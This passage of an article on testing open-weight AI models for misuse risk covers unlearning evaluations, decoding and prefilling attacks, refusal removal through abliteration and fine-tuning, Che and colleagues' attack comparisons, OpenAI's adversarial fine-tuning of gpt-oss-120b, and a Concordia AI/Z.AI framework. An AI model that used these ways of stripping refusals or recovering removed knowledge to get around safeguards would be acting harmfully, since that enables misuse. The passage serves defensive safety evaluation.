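C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 4 of 200 answers are revealing, a batch of 64 has about a 79% chance of containing at least one.

One of their tests uses facts about invented authors. The table gives scores for a Llama model with about one billion parameters, where 1 means an answer always reveals the fact.

| Model | One answer | Worst of 128 answers |
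|---|---|---|
| Trained on the facts | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Trained, then unlearned (NPO method) | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Trained, then unlearned (BLUR-NPO method) | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| Trained without the facts | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Trained, then unlearned (the team's own method) | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The fourth row is the control, a model that never saw the facts, so its score of 0.62 must come from lucky guesses or a lenient scorer. Most of NPO's 0.75 may have the same explanation, and only the difference of 0.13 suggests remaining knowledge. The team's own method scores far below the control, which shows that its model avoids the right answers, unlike a model that never learned them.

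A 7B model treated with the unlearning method RMU revealed more hazardous biology knowledge as the team sampled its answers more widely. One treated with NPO stayed at 26% on the same questions, about the level of guessing, however often the team asked. But it had stopped giving sensible answers, and when the team added an "I don't know" option, it chose that more than 90% of the time. An evaluator who didn't also test the model on harmless tasks might have judged the unlearning successful.

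The top-p cut-off affected leakage more than temperature did, so a developer who tests only with a strict cut-off will miss leakage that an attacker finds by loosening it. If leakage exceeds the control's, the model still has the knowledge, and changing the sampler settings can bring some of it out. If leakage doesn't exceed the control's, the evaluator still has to try changing the weights.

### Editing the weights

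Abliteration takes less compute to test than other edits. Evaluators should try several versions, choose among them using requests kept out of the final test, and give the baseline and the decoding attacks a comparable number of tries. If an edited model answers harmful requests and keeps its scores on harmless tasks, the developer should treat all the information in the model as available to attackers. If decoding attacks produce better answers than the edited model, the edit has probably left some refusals in place or damaged the model, and the evaluator should improve the edit.

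Che and colleagues studied how well changes to a model's internals predict the success of other attacks. They took the 8B Llama 3 chat model, applied eight unlearning methods to its knowledge of hazardous biology, and saved versions at several stages, for a total of 65 models. They then ran eleven attacks on each:

- Five changed only the prompt. Three searched automatically for strings of text that worked, one had a language model keep rewriting the request, and one used a prompt written by a person.
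- Six tampered with the model. Two altered its activations while it ran, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, one of them on harmless text.

The table shows accuracy on the biology questions for the most successful version of each of three methods, none of which was a decoding attack. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
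|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

In a test limited to prompts, representation rerouting would have appeared to remove nearly all the knowledge. TAR held up best, but its model often had trouble writing fluently, a problem also seen in other tests.

The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. When the researchers added attacks that the UK's AI Security Institute had developed and kept from the rest of the team, fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65. Milder changes, such as deleting weights or training on harmless text, were less powerful but tended to succeed on the same models as the prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical model that predicted the worst prompt attack raised the correlation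 between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

These results support using fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what unknown prompts could do. The estimate can still be too low, since the institute's attacks beat fine-tuning on five models. All the models also came from the same original 8B model. In a smaller test on nine models trained to refuse, fine-tuning again tended to beat the prompts, but nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation.

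It is an open question whether fine-tuning also sets an upper limit on what decoding attacks can elicit. This seems likely for ordinary models, because both methods undo the same shallow refusals. It is doubtful for models built to resist fine-tuning, since a safeguard like SEAM can ruin a model when an attacker fine-tunes it but do nothing when the attacker prefills the start of its response. Testing such a model only by fine-tuning could underestimate the worst case.

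### Fine-tuning, and OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Fine-tuning comes last because it takes the most resources and can change the model the most. The first stage removes refusals or restores removed knowledge, and a short run is often enough. Che and colleagues undid the best unlearning methods within 16 training steps, using at most 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. The second stage tries to add skill. An evaluator can always spend more on this stage, so they have to report the budget, data and expertise behind the result.

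Wallace and colleagues carried out both stages on a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b before its release. They removed its refusals by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser, on public and internal questions and on laboratory procedures into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it in a command-line environment on 264 competition problems and blocked the websites that published solutions.

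They also tried to improve the model's performance with methods that took fewer resources. Having it answer biology questions several times and taking the most common answer did not help. In hacking, they trained it on a stronger model's successful solutions and let it choose the best of several next steps, but nothing added more than four percentage points.

The researchers compared the result with three open-weight models and with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level. For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what an attacker could access by jailbreaking it.

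| Biology test | Trained gpt-oss against o3 | Trained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | one point better | level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek-R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | worse | no clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished procedures | worse | clearly better |

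SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the trained model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with a browser. In hacking, o3 matched or beat every version of gpt-oss.

The team concluded that releasing the model might slightly increase biological risk without substantially advancing what open models could do. The 2025 paper says that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights. The abstract of the 2026 ICLR version says instead that the results led the team to believe the "net new harm" from the release was limited. The tests support this claim about harm only indirectly, because most of them measured skill on harmless tasks.

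The best evidence against the paper's conclusion is in its own comparison table. On the troubleshooting test, the released model was clearly better than the three open models, even without harmful training. This test was the newest, and models were the least likely to have seen its answers in training. Good results on the older tests may partly reflect familiarity with their questions. One exception out of four doesn't overturn the conclusion, but it concerns practical laboratory work, where experts still outperformed every model.

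The comparison also sets a gpt-oss fully trained for harm against rivals that had no such training. Training them too would probably have narrowed the gap, so the comparison makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it is. The other limitations the team admits may have led it to underestimate the model. The training data was small and included no newly discovered flaws in real software, and the tools were basic. A determined attacker could also train the model further on the biological texts that OpenAI had partly left out of its original training.

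The evidence on that last point is mixed. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology-related datasets when training gpt-oss. The team compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without the reduction, and found no clear difference in biology. They suggest that putting the missing text back might bring no quick gains, but they also list not having done so as a possible shortcoming of their work. Casper and colleagues take the result as a sign that the effectiveness of filtering depends heavily on how a developer does it, since O'Brien and colleagues' stricter filter worked well on smaller models.

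Outsiders can't repeat the work either, because the team withheld the trained weights and the details of the method to avoid helping attackers. SecureBio's tests are only a partial check because they measure the trained model, not whether someone else could have trained it better. The results also date from August 2025, so they provide little evidence about a model released today or about what attackers can now do with this one.

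Decoding attacks do not weaken OpenAI's argument for release, although the company apparently tested none in this study. The team assumed that attackers would remove all refusals, so the later success of prefilling does not change its estimate of what the model can do. Prefilling's success would have been a serious problem for a developer who had relied on the refusals.

### What current guidance asks for

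The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends that developers judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of it, not by how it behaves on release. Before release, developers should simulate tampering through fine-tuning, weight edits and changes to activations, and give auditors full access to the weights. They should also compare the model with existing tools and closed models to estimate its marginal risk.

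International research priorities published in July 2026 also include worst-case tests before release, in which testers deliberately retrain a model to cause harm, and tests of whether removed knowledge can be trained back in.

Tampering tests, like ordinary tests, give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because a simulated attack shows only what one evaluator managed to extract. The bound from tampering tests is usually higher, but the framework overstates it by describing these tests as giving "tighter upper bounds". Che and colleagues make the more modest claim that fine-tuning gives conservative estimates of other attacks in their experiments.

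The section on tests before release also leaves out much of what makes a result trustworthy. It lists interventions such as fine-tuning, steering and merging several models, but not prefilling or changes to the sampler. It doesn't specify how many tries an attack or a baseline should get, or how to check the judge. A developer could follow it and still report 25% for a model like gpt-oss-120b, though the fine-tuning test should reveal the mistake.

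The framework sorts models into three groups after testing. A developer may release the weights in full only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and later modifications, such as uncensored copies. For riskier models, the framework recommends options such as staged release or access for vetted researchers. The developer should suspend the release if a model crosses a red line, which the framework defines separately for areas such as biological threats and hacking. Z.AI released its own GLM-5.3 first to vetted security partners, then to customers through its service, and published the weights once the safety tests were complete.

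Developers should test again after a material change to the training data, training methods, model design, tool use or form of release. They do not need to test again each time a new attack is published. Retesting a model that is already public could do little beyond informing defenders, and the developer can add the attack to the tests for the next model, with the same number of tries as the other attacks.
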